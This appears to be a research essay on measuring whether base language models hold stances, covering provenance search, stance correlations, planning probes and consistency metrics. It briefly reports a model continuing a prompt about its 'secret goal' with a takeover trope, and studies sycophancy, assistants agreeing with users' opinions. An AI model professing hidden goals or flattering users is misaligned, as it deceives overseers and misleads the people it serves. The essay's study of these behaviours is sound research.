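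The same subtraction is the basis of a method for making models follow instructions better. Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, worked on cases where a familiar pattern overrides the task. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "The alphabet except H: A-B-C-D-E-F-G-", and it still preferred H. Their method runs the model a second time without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of raw scores:

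$$L_O+\alpha\,(L_O-L_W)$$

The method scores each token as $L_O + \alpha(L_O - L_W)$, where $L_O$ is the token's score after the original prompt, $L_W$ is its score after the weakened one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Removing the instruction raised the score of H from −74.8 to −68.1 and that of I from −77.8 to −73.8, so the instruction had lowered H's score more than I's. With $\alpha$ = 4, H scores −101.6 and I scores −93.8, so the model picks I, the right answer. With $\alpha$ = 2, the method improved results in 41 of 44 combinations of model and task. Several of the eleven models were base models.

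These results suggest that the difference between two prompts carries usable information even when it is too small to change the output. But the tasks had right answers, and the researchers knew which part of the prompt should matter. An open prompt about a zoo has no right answer, so in an essay experiment the difference can show only in which direction the prompt shifts the essay.

Douglas and colleagues also define a "strong prior", which a text creates if removing the task description barely changes the model's probabilities. By default they measure the change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The same measure can compare how often completions reach each conclusion. If completions of the open prompt split 60%, 25% and 15% among three conclusions, and completions of a leaning prompt split 80%, 8% and 12%, the distance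 is 0.20. If a leaning prompt and its counterpart both give shares close to the open prompt's, the model is probably responding to something the prompts share, such as the title or the genre.

### Whether a base model has a conclusion in view

A base model that writes an essay for closing the zoo may have planned that conclusion from the start or reached it one sentence at a time. The distribution of conclusions across completions helps distinguish the two. Every completion of a prompt starts from the same internal state, because chance enters only when the software draws the first token. If 60 completions favour closing the zoo and 25 favour keeping it, that state can't have fixed the conclusion, though it may have favoured one. A split of 98 to 2 would be harder to interpret, because the model may have planned the conclusion, or each sentence may have made the same next step likely.

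*From Simulation to Enaction* uses the same kind of test in its topic experiment. The researchers sampled 50 completions of each of eight prompts on different subjects, including "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". The post-trained model's choices varied much less than the base model's. The researchers conclude that the post-trained model settles on a topic before writing its first word, while the base model leaves the choice open.

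Another experiment supports the claim about the post-trained model. The researchers asked it to answer a prompt and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. After it had freely chosen a food, they replaced its stored representation of the prompt with that of a prompt about haggis, and it wrongly reported that someone else had written the beginning. They could produce this error in all eight subjects, which suggests that the model had stored its intended topic along with the prompt and compared its answer with that topic.

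This is good evidence that a base model can start without a settled topic, but only indirect evidence about conclusions. All eight prompts were instructions, so some of the base model's variety may reflect uncertainty about the kind of document it was continuing. Naming a food also takes only a word or two, while an essay's conclusion may emerge from several paragraphs of reasons, and a prompt about a council vote includes no request for a conclusion.

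Base models seem to plan over short distances. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small model. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable words or ideas. They counted a feature as planning if it represented a later word and if suppressing it removed that word and changed both the next token and the text in between.

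The researchers took 60 short programming tasks that the post-trained model could solve and were able to classify 24 of them, 13 in which the model planned and 11 in which it improvised. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure it was working toward two incompatible formulas at once, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, it wrote the right one. They conclude that post-training refines planning that already exists in the base model. Since they chose only tasks that the post-trained model could solve, the scores make the base model look worse than a fair selection would. Still, the two competing formulas show how a base model might begin an essay while working toward two different conclusions.

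Even the post-trained version doesn't always plan its rhymes. Given a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", it used "habit" as the rhyme but showed no sign of having chosen the word in advance. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did plan its rhyme for nearly the same line.

A model that plans a few words ahead has not necessarily planned an essay's conclusion. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) tested how well the internal states of a Llama and a Qwen model predicted later tokens as the models generated random items. The predictions were drastically weaker for more distant tokens. They improved as the models generated more text, which fits the idea that the text already written increasingly constrains what follows.

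In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to predict a model's next paragraph from its internal state at a paragraph break. They used two methods to turn the state of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct into text, then compared that text with the paragraph the model actually wrote. The methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, on a scale where unrelated text scored 0.20 and a new attempt with the full context scored 0.82. Showing the model only the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, so the state at the break was about as informative as those five tokens.

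The state contained much more about the subject than about the details. The method that was better at recovering subjects produced text in at least a related field 76% of the time, but it matched the paragraph's details to a moderate degree only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the other method. When the researchers tried to recover an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt, they got the general subject fairly often but very little else. In a separate test with Gemma 2 9B, the next paragraph's topic was hardly detectable until the model reached the break before that paragraph.

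Pochinkov and colleagues measured all of this on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small, post-trained model, rather than on a base model. They sampled the texts at temperature 0.3, which makes them easier to predict than the texts in an essay experiment would be. They also looked for a text's subjects and details rather than the side it would take. A text's side is simpler than its outline, so a model could conceivably represent it much earlier.

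A tester can study when the conclusion is settled without looking inside the model. The tester cuts a finished completion after each sentence, samples 50 new continuations from each cut, and calculates the entropy of their conclusions, which measures how much is still undecided. Suppose the entropy is 1.35 bits after the prompt, 1.30 after a sentence about the age of the zoo, and 0.40 after a sentence about elephants pacing on concrete, two paragraphs before the verdict. The sentence about the elephants did most to settle the conclusion, even though it doesn't mention closing the zoo.

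## Checking what a completion owes to the training text

The tester has to search the training text to find out how much of a completion comes from it. Sampling shows how often a model writes a full argument, but not whether the model has seen that argument before, and the coding scheme could count a memorised newspaper column as almost entirely new.

### Four possible origins

Suppose a completion of an open zoo prompt argues for closing the zoo because elephants need more room than a city can offer, and because the same money would protect more of them in the wild. There are four possibilities:

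- The model copied the passage. Long stretches of it match one training document word for word and in the same order. Stock phrases such as "a decision is expected on Thursday" don't count, since many documents contain them.
- The model paraphrased a known argument. One document reaches the same conclusion for the same reasons, in other words.
- The model combined known arguments in a new way. Each reason appears somewhere in the training text, but the search finds no document that uses both to support this conclusion.
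- The argument has no close precedent. The search finds no document that gives one of the reasons, or none that treats it as a reason for closing a zoo.

A single document can establish copying or paraphrase, but a verdict of "new combination" or "no close precedent" depends on searches that found nothing, so it is only as reliable as those searches. Many completions will be mixed, for example with a copied opening and a paraphrased reason further down, so the tester should classify each reason separately before classifying the whole text.

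### Counting identical wording

The simplest search looks for identical wording. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. In 2021, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues introduced RAVEN, a set of tests that measured how much of a model's output was missing from its training text:

$$\text{n-gram novelty} = \frac{\text{n-grams in the output that the training text lacks}}{\text{all n-grams in the output}}$$

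In tests, language models including GPT-2 sometimes copied passages of more than 1,000 words from their training text. N-gram counts are a good way to catch such copying but a poor way to detect borrowed ideas.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "No enclosure can give an elephant a decent life", and the model writes "No enclosure could give an elephant a good life". Only two of the nine words differ, but every five-word sequence in the new sentence includes one of them. Unless another training document contains any of those sequences, the 5-gram novelty is 100%, although the meaning has barely changed. Half of the two-word sequences still match, but sequences that short match almost any text.

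Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) describe several later measures in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) proposed one of them, the harmonic mean of a text's n-gram novelty and a quality score from a language model. A text with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores only 0.18, so original nonsense scores low. However, n-gram novelty still counts a paraphrase as new.

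*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no match with a probability. For each word, the method finds the longest run of words just before it that also occurs in the training text, then calculates how often the same word comes next there. If the longest run is "the zoo should", and "close" follows 4 of its 40 occurrences, the probability is 0.1. An expression made of improbable words counts as more novel. Because unusual wording isn't always creative, the study also compares these scores with people's judgments of which expressions are creative.

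### Searching open training corpora

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced the search engine behind this calculation. Its index is somewhat like a dictionary: it sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, so the engine can find a phrase without reading the whole corpus.

*OLMoTrace* uses the same kind of index to trace a model's responses. The tool finds every sequence of tokens in the response that occurs verbatim in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. It keeps the longest and most unusual sequences, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and fetches up to ten training documents for each. It then ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and response. In one example, the tool traced the line "I'm going on an adventure" in a model's Tolkien-style story to fan fiction about Hobbits.

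The tool never continues a match past a full stop, so a copied paragraph appears as several separate matches, and the tester has to check whether they come from the same document in the same order. The tool also discards most of the shorter or more ordinary matches, so a sentence it doesn't highlight may still occur in the training data.

The training text a tester can search depends on the model. infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public search service, lists indexes for the Pile, which Pythia trained on, and for the OLMo 2 data. One OLMo 2 index holds 4.6 trillion tokens from the main pretraining phase and leaves out the late data. It is therefore a good match for a checkpoint from before the late data, the second model suggested for the zoo experiment.

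The list has no index for Olmo 3's newer data. *Olmo 3* integrates with OLMoTrace in the developer's online playground, where people chat with post-trained models. A tester could trace the base model's completions by downloading the training data and building an index, but that would be a large job because the main mix has about 6 trillion tokens. TrueBase has no index either. The best substitute may be infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint*, which offers web crawls from early 2025. A match there shows that an argument was on the web, but not that TrueBase trained on it.

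The public service can also count places where two phrases occur near each other, by default within 100 tokens. A tester could look for "elephant" or "elephants" near "more room" or "more space". If a phrase has more than 50,000 matches, the service examines only a random sample of the documents that contain it. According to the documentation, even a search for "birds" near "oil" can return zero for this reason, so a zero for common words is very weak evidence that they never occur near each other.

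Exact search works badly when a model changes the names in a text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The tool did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how high the true source ranked. Each new name split a long match into short pieces that many documents shared.

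The names and local details in an essay about an invented zoo can't match anything in the training text, even if the model took the rest of the argument from a column about a real zoo. Before searching, the tester should rewrite each reason without local detail. For example, "Rebuilding the elephant house would cost more than the zoo earns in ten years" might become "keeping elephants costs a zoo more than it can afford".

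### Searching by meaning

Davydov and colleagues searched for similar meaning instead. They worked with SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models whose pretraining text is public, and defined the novelty of an output $y$ as its distance from the closest document $d$ in the corpus $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{C}} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

Here $\phi$ turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction.

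The search has three stages. The first uses embeddings to fetch the 100 chunks of training text closest to the output. The second cuts the output into pieces of 50 to 500 tokens and uses a slower, more precise model to find the highest similarity between each piece and those chunks. The third divides the result by the median score that human text from outside the corpus gets in the same search. If a piece of model output scores 0.66 and the human median is 0.60, the calibrated score is 1.1, so the output is slightly closer to the training text than new human writing is.

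The models continued the first 1,000 tokens of 1,210 human-written Reddit and scientific documents. SmolLM scored about 1, and SmolLM2's output was slightly closer to its training text. The base models' output was closer still when they started from an empty prompt, though the similarity fell as the pieces got longer. A two-sentence prompt is longer than an empty one but much shorter than 1,000 tokens, so the similarity of its completions to the training text might fall somewhere in between.

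The researchers also compared correct answers from base and post-trained models, and found that the post-trained ones were generally more novel. These scores need careful interpretation, as their example about swallowing gum shows. The base version of SmolLM2 1.7B produced an answer that swallowing gum isn't harmful, which scored 4.88. The post-trained version produced a warning about a blocked digestive system, which scored 0.51 (lower is more novel). The researchers counted both answers as correct, but the reference answer is that the gum passes through, so the post-trained model's answer looks more like a mistake.

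Incoherent text can look novel for the same reason. The researchers labelled some of the open-ended outputs by hand and removed the incoherent ones, but the results didn't change significantly. They caution that the scores apply to whole sets of texts and can't be used to identify memorised content, so we can't use a low similarity score for one zoo essay to tell which of the four cases it is.

Embeddings may also place arguments for opposite conclusions close together. An essay for closing a zoo and an essay for keeping it open, for example, share a subject and much of their vocabulary. The tester should use embedding search to collect candidates and leave the decision to human readers. For each reason in the completion, coders could read the 100 closest passages and mark those that give the same reason for the same conclusion. The completion is a paraphrase if one document contains all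 the reasons, and probably a new combination if they come from different documents.

### Why finding nothing doesn't prove originality

Even if all these searches fail to find one of the reasons, the training text may still contain it in another language, or in an argument about circuses that the search ranked too low. A premise may be in one document and the inference from it in another. The index may also be incomplete.

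A reason may have no close precedent in the training text because it is a bad reason. The disconnected zoo essay moved from bus timetables to trust in the council, and probably no document in any corpus does the same, but this hardly counts in the model's favour. "No close precedent" should therefore mean only that a search of a named corpus, by named methods, found nothing similar. The tester should judge separately whether the reason supports the conclusion.

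A match with the training text can also be misleading, and *OLMoTrace* warns against treating the documents it retrieves as causes of the output. A model that repeats a sentence from one column may have learned the point from many others.

Influence functions estimate how much a single training document shaped a model's answer to a particular question. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes a study that used them to examine social reasoning, such as interpreting people's beliefs and intentions. The method takes too much computation to apply to trillions of tokens. Removing the relevant documents and training the model again would be a more direct test, but this is practical only for small models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 30, 2026) announced five fully open base models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training code,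 but models of that size may not write full arguments at all.

### Whether training text predicts a model's stance

A model could take all its reasons from its training text and still favour one side more often than that text does. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the political stances in training data with the stances that models express. They used Olmo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose training data don't overlap.

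The researchers drew random samples from the pretraining data, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. After they removed text in other languages, each sample had about 175,000 to 474,000 documents. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. If only one model labelled a document as leaning left or right, the researchers used that label. If the two models gave opposite leanings, they used Gemma's label.

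Most documents were neutral. Between 3.1% and 4.5% of each sample leaned left, and between 1.4% and 2.2% leaned right. The samples had 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. The real imbalance may be larger, because the two models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones in a test on news articles.

A third model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled documents as supporting, opposing or neutral towards eight policy issues, including a larger welfare state, tighter limits on migration and stronger environmental protection. To check it, two people labelled 200 documents (average kappa 0.655), and the model achieved an F1 score of 0.81 against their agreed labels. With $S$ supporting and $O$ opposing documents, the stance of a corpus on an issue is

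$$S_{pol} = \frac{S-O}{S+O}$$

For example, 971 documents from the Pile supported a larger welfare state and 447 opposed it, which gives a stance score of 0.37. A corpus with equal numbers of documents on both sides would score 0.

To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They wrote each statement in six versions, including a negation and one with the opposite meaning, and combined these with 12 prompt wordings. They then sampled each of the 72 combinations 30 times at temperature 1. This gave 2,160 answers per statement, or about half a million per model. The stance of model $m$ on policy $p$ is

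$$\text{Stance}_{(p,m)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{J}_p|}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{J}_p} a_{p,j}\, r_{m,j}$$

$\mathcal{J}_p$ is the set of statements that the model answered and that are relevant to the policy. The response $r_{m,j}$ runs from −1 (consistent disagreement with statement $j$) to 1 (consistent agreement), and $a_{p,j}$ is 1 if agreeing supports the policy and −1 if agreeing opposes it. Suppose a model's response is 0.6 to free childcare and −0.2 to lowering unemployment benefits. Both responses count in favour of a larger welfare state, so the average stance is (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4.

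The researchers then calculated the correlation between corpus and model across the eight issues.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, base | Main pretraining mix | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | Late-phase mix | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Falcon2 11B | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia 12B | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

After further training on instructions and answers, Olmo 3's correlation, now measured against the data from that stage, rose only to 0.96. The researchers conclude that the match between data and stance is already present after pretraining.

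These correlations are strong, but each is based on only eight points, so the intervals are wide. Pythia's result isn't statistically significant, which Ceron and colleagues attribute to the many unusable answers it gave. Base models in general also answered less consistently than post-trained ones. The lack of a significant result for Pythia limits what these correlations can show about pure prediction, because Pythia's data predate ChatGPT, while Olmo 3's base model had already trained on instruction data.

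The study also can't show that each model follows its own training data specifically. The pretraining corpora have very similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. RefinedWeb and the Pile correlate at 0.997, which mathematically implies that Falcon2's stances must correlate at between 0.84 and 0.91 with those of the Pile, which it wasn't trained on. Something common to most English web text could explain the results just as well as the contents of a particular corpus. Ceron and colleagues say that the correlations don't establish a cause, and that changing the data might not change a model's stance proportionally.

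Agreeing with a statement is also much easier than writing an essay that argues for it. And correlation doesn't measure overall strength, so a model could express every stance at a tenth of its strength in the corpus and still have a correlation of 1.

A tester could adapt the method to essays by comparing the conclusions of completions with those of training documents on the same dispute. In the earlier example, 60 completions favoured closing the zoo and 25 favoured keeping it, a stance of 0.41 on the scale used for the corpus. If training documents about zoo closures scored around 0.4, the model would be matching the balance of opinion in its data. If they scored around −0.4, the completions' stance would need another explanation, perhaps something in the prompt. A match on one dispute could easily be a coincidence, so the tester would need to compare a few dozen disputes.

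### How people continue the same openings

The share of completions that are full arguments means little without knowing how often people argue after the same opening. If a model argues in 35% of its completions of a prompt that didn't ask for an argument, people who begin articles the same way may argue about as often. At temperature 1 and without top-p sampling, a base model that predicted text perfectly would argue as often as the people who wrote its training text do after that opening.

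No human-written articles begin with the invented zoo prompts, so the tester has to start from human documents. The tester collects articles about local disputes, cuts each one after its first two sentences, and gives those sentences to the model. The rest of each article is the human continuation. Coders should read the human and model continuations in mixed order, without knowing which is which, and both should have the same length limit.

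The articles must be newer than the model's training data, or the model may reproduce endings from that data. Infini-News can search a news collection for an exact phrase and limit the results to pages a crawler saved in a given year, including 2026. A tester could search for "whether to close the zoo", or for similar phrases about libraries and swimming pools. The crawl year may differ from the publication year, so the tester also has to check each article's publication date.

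Newer articles are more likely to have been written by a chatbot, which would spoil the human baseline. For Pythia, the tester can avoid this by using articles published after its training data ends but before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. More recent models have no such gap, so the best alternative may be articles from newspapers that ban machine-written text, though a ban doesn't guarantee that a person wrote them.

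Suppose 30% of the human continuations and 35% of the model's are full arguments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs $n$ texts of each kind:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.30(0.70)+0.35(0.65)\bigr]}{(0.35-0.30)^2} \approx 1{,}372$$

The table shows how much smaller samples would reveal, assuming the observed shares are exactly 30% and 35%.

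| Texts of each kind | 95% interval for the difference | Chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 to 18 points | 12% |
| 400 | −1.5 to 11.5 points | 33% |
| 1,400 | 1.5 to 8.5 points | 81% |

A sample of 100 texts of each kind would not be enough to tell whether the model argues less often than people do or considerably more often. Larger differences are much easier to detect. If the model argued in 50% of its completions, about 90 texts of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.

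These figures assume that every text has a different opening. Fourteen openings with 100 completions each would give 1,400 model texts but only 14 human ones, because each article has a single real continuation. Extra completions can't make up for a shortage of articles. With 400 articles, even an unlimited number of completions would give only a 59% chance of detecting the five-point difference.

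## Telling a stable leaning from a simulated author

In the running example, 60 of 100 completions of the open zoo prompt favour closing the zoo and 25 favour keeping it. If the split survives rewording and appears again in prompts about aquariums and pony rides, the tester has found a stable leaning, but still doesn't know where it comes from. The model may be predicting what the sort of person who opens an article this way would write, it may favour one side whoever the writer is, or the verdict may follow from the wording with no position behind it.

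### Three accounts of the same essay

The simulated-author account starts from the fact that people wrote most of the training text. A model that can infer who is writing will predict the next words better. *Jan's Shortform*, a forum post, traces this idea to "Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. In the post's summary, language models learn the hidden properties of whatever process produced their training data. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) applied the idea to chatbots, and in a comment on that essay distinguished the model, a simulator, from the character it produces, a simulacrum.

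Marks and colleagues illustrate the idea with a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and the model has him write a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what both characters want and of the story's implicit author. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about David's goals but risky to talk about the model's. On this account, the case for closing the zoo reflects the views of the essay's simulated author, not the model's.

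They also describe a post-trained model that stated a goal it almost certainly didn't get from post-training. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its "secret goal of". That wording required a goal to follow, and the model continued with making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeovers.

A short prompt seldom identifies one author, so the conclusion distribution is a mixture over the authors it might have:

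$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(c \mid a, x)$$

Here $a$ is a kind of author, $x$ is the prompt and $c$ is the conclusion. Suppose that, among completions that reach a verdict, the model writes as an animal-welfare campaigner in 60% and as a zoo member in 40%. If 95% of the campaigners and 35% of the members want the zoo closed, then 0.57 + 0.14, or 71%, of these completions favor closing it. The running example has the same split once the inconclusive texts are left out. By contrast, the extra training on Dennett's works put nearly all the probability on one author.

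A model could reach the same 71% by favouring closure 71% of the time whichever author it was simulating. This own-leaning account doesn't require the model to want anything. Its training data contains far more text by some kinds of people than by others. If it has learned little about how zookeepers argue, it may fill the gap with opinions common elsewhere in that data, and so simulate zookeepers who want zoos closed. Understanding AI suggests that chatbots' left-leaning tendencies probably come from pretraining data that developers largely share. The correlations between corpora and models' stances in the previous section fit this account, but they would also be expected if the model were faithfully simulating a mixture of authors.

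Marks and colleagues also discuss a bolder version, in which a model has its own agency and plays characters for its own reasons. In the opposing view, the model is a neutral engine that runs the characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the characters explain, and they ask this about assistants, not base models.

On the local-pattern account, the model has learned which words tend to follow which. Sentences about elephants pacing on concrete usually come before criticism of zoos, so the model continues them with criticism. The essay may still be coherent, but its verdict depends on the exact wording of the text so far, and a paraphrase could have led to the opposite verdict.

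The accounts differ in what they predict when the tester changes one thing at a time.

| Account | New implied author | New wording, same meaning | Related question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated author | Stance changes to suit the author | Little change | The view that author would probably hold |
| Own leaning | Stance stays on the same side, or moves less than real authors differ | Little change | The same side, whoever the author is |
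| Local pattern | Stance changes if the new words usually accompany one side | Stance may change | No dependable relation |

More than one account can be true of the same model. The simulated author and the local pattern are the hardest to separate, because a cue about the author is also made of words. A byline that mentions an elephant sanctuary might lead the model to produce an essay against zoos because it has inferred the writer's values, or because the word "sanctuary" often appears near such essays.

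### How much short text reveals about its author

The simulated-author account works only if models can infer something about a writer from a short text, and large base models can. Understanding AI gave 143 words from a recent article by Timothy B. Lee to the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, and the model named Lee as the author. The article was newer than the model, so the model can't have memorised it.

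However, the model imitated Lee poorly when asked to continue the article. A model can name a writer without being able to reproduce that writer's views, so an essay could simulate the right author but express opinions that author doesn't hold. This was also a single informal test on a journalist with a lot of published work.

The first open zoo prompt has only 28 words, including its title, and no specific author. It can hardly identify an individual, though it may suggest a type of writer, such as a local reporter. The completion then adds evidence about the writer, and a phrase sampled by chance in its second sentence may settle who is speaking. Two completions of the same prompt can therefore have very different simulated authors.

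*SAE truesight*, a proposal on Gwern's website, would measure how much information about the author improves a model's predictions. The experimenter would fix the model's internal representation of the author as one person, have it predict another person's text, and record how much worse it does. The proposal's example figure is 0.01 bits per character. Over a 2,000-character essay, that would total 20 bits, making the text about a million times more likely under the right author than under the wrong one. A tester without access to the model's internals can do a rough version by comparing a finished article's log-probabilities under a true byline and a false one.

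### Consistency without a stance

An earlier study measured how steady models' opinions are when the question changes. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving. They compared a model's answers in four ways:

- across paraphrases of one question
- across different questions on one topic
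- between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of one question
- across English, Chinese, German and Japanese translations

For multiple-choice questions, each answer is a probability distribution $P_i$ over the options. The researchers find the central distribution $C^*$ that is closest to all of them on average, then average the distances from it:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}(C^*, P_i), \qquad \mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

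$M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Identical answers score 0. With two options, the reported maximum is about 0.46, for a model that swings between complete support and complete opposition. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 0.22 in that case, and the square root of that value is about 0.46. The published scores therefore appear to be square roots.

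On controversial American topics, the base version of Llama 3 70B had an average inconsistency score of 0.12 across related questions, compared with 0.19 for the chat version. The finding that the base model is about 60% more consistent within topics is based on these averages. The base model's scores also varied less between topics, from 0.07 to 0.20, while the chat model's ranged from 0 on women's rights to 0.45 on euthanasia. However, the chat model was more consistent across paraphrases.

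The base model doesn't necessarily have the firmer opinions, as four invented models show when each is asked about the zoo in two wordings. Direction is the average probability of closing the zoo minus the average probability of keeping it, and divergence is on the same scale as the published scores.

| Model | Close/keep, wording 1 | Close/keep, wording 2 | Direction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
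| A | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 95/5 | 95/5 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 60/40 | 40/60 | 0 | 0.07 |
| D | 95/5 | 5/95 | 0 | 0.38 |

Models A and B are both perfectly consistent, but A has no stance and B has a strong one, so consistency alone doesn't show whether a model has a stance. Direction alone isn't enough either, because it doesn't distinguish A's indifference from D's wide swings. A tester therefore has to report both direction and divergence. Only a model like B, with a clear direction and low divergence, has a stable stance on the zoo.

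Model C changes sides with every wording, but its score of 0.07 is better than the Llama base model's average because it never favors either side strongly enough to be very inconsistent. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that post-training makes models hold their answers more firmly. Some of the base model's apparent consistency could therefore come from weak preferences. By contrast, Moore and colleagues' human participants, who averaged 0.29 across related questions, each picked one option, which counts as complete certainty, so any change of mind scored as a full reversal.

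The wording of the questions could also affect the comparison between topics. "Yes" meant support in 94% of the English questions on uncontroversial American topics and in 65% of those on controversial ones. A model that always output "yes" would therefore appear more consistent on the uncontroversial topics, the pattern the researchers found in chat models.

Moore and colleagues call consistency a necessary condition for a model to have values, not proof that it has them, and they leave aside whether models have beliefs. Their base-model figures come from the probabilities models assign to multiple-choice options, and their comparison with open-ended answers covers only chat models. The study therefore doesn't show whether a base model's essays would agree with its multiple-choice answers.

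### Two ways of treating base models' answers

*Value Drifts*, from October 2025, instead scored written responses to 50 questions on each of eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. The study began with base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with three to eight billion parameters, and added "Response:" after each question so that they would answer it. It took five samples per question at temperature 0.7, with at most 256 tokens each. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each response supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and two of the researchers agreed with 92% of 100 sampled labels.

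Averaging over samples and questions gives the model's position on a topic, for example 0.3 support, 0.5 neutral and 0.2 oppose. This is close to what a test for stable leanings needs, because it combines many questions and keeps the direction of the answers. But the average hides how answers vary between questions. A topic score of 0.5 support and 0.5 oppose could come from a model that is evenly split on every question, or from one that is certain of opposite answers on different questions. "Neutral" is also ambiguous for a base model, since it could describe either a balanced answer or one that wanders off the subject. And "Response:" implies a particular kind of author, probably someone filling in a form or writing an answer for a training dataset.

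The study did not examine what pretraining contributes, but it shows how quickly instruction data can replace a base model's stances. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its neutral share on immigration by 0.38, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised its support by 0.15 instead. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. If a base model's pretraining mix includes instruction data, its apparent leaning may come partly from that data.

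A year later, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, decided not to score base models. They used American survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently, and took the most probable option number as the model's answer. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B chose the first option on at least 94.9% of questions in every set. Liu and colleagues concluded that these answers couldn't be read as preferences, because the models hadn't been trained to respond in that format.

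This is a pure case of the local-pattern account. Such a model would also pass a paraphrase test almost perfectly if the options stayed in the same order. Leaving the base models out was reasonable for that study, but it doesn't show that they have no leanings. Taking only the most probable option is equivalent to sampling at temperature 0, so a slight preference for "1" may be hiding a weaker preference about the subject.

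Reversing the order of the options can separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a position. Suppose a model gives closing the zoo a probability of 70% when closing is listed first and 40% when it is listed second. The average is 55%, a slight preference for closing. The first option gets 70% in one order and 60% in the other, an average of 65%, so the preference for the first position is stronger. Free-form essays avoid numbered options.

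### Whether base models echo opinions in the prompt

A model that repeats whatever opinion it has just read has no leaning and is barely simulating an author. Researchers have studied this behavior mostly as sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users, and their results for base models conflict.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at each stage of training. In one benchmark, a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. The base models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time, and the finished assistants 92% to 94%. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers excluded responses without a clear stance, so these figures don't measure how often the base models failed to take one. At least one of the three,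 Olmo 3, was trained on instruction data before post-training.

Older results also disagree with each other. Perez and colleagues found in 2022, according to Yao and colleagues, that large pretrained models already agreed with users' opinions. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist (2023) ran the questions about language research on OpenAI's base models and found almost no such effect. In a rerun posted under the same article, davinci agreed with the user 56.7% of the time and davinci-002 52.6%. Assistant text in the newer training data might explain part of the gap between these figures and 71%, but it can't explain the 2022 result, because those models were trained before ChatGPT existed.

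nostalgebraist also asked how a base model could know that the assistant in such a dialogue agrees with the user so strongly. On the simulated-author account, the question is a good one. The user and the assistant are different speakers, and nothing in the transcript says that they think alike, so agreement near 50% would be a sensible prediction. An essay has one speaker. When a fixed prompt states that the zoo should close, the next sentence normally comes from the person who just said so, and a good prediction would nearly always keep that view. None of these benchmarks measures how often it does.

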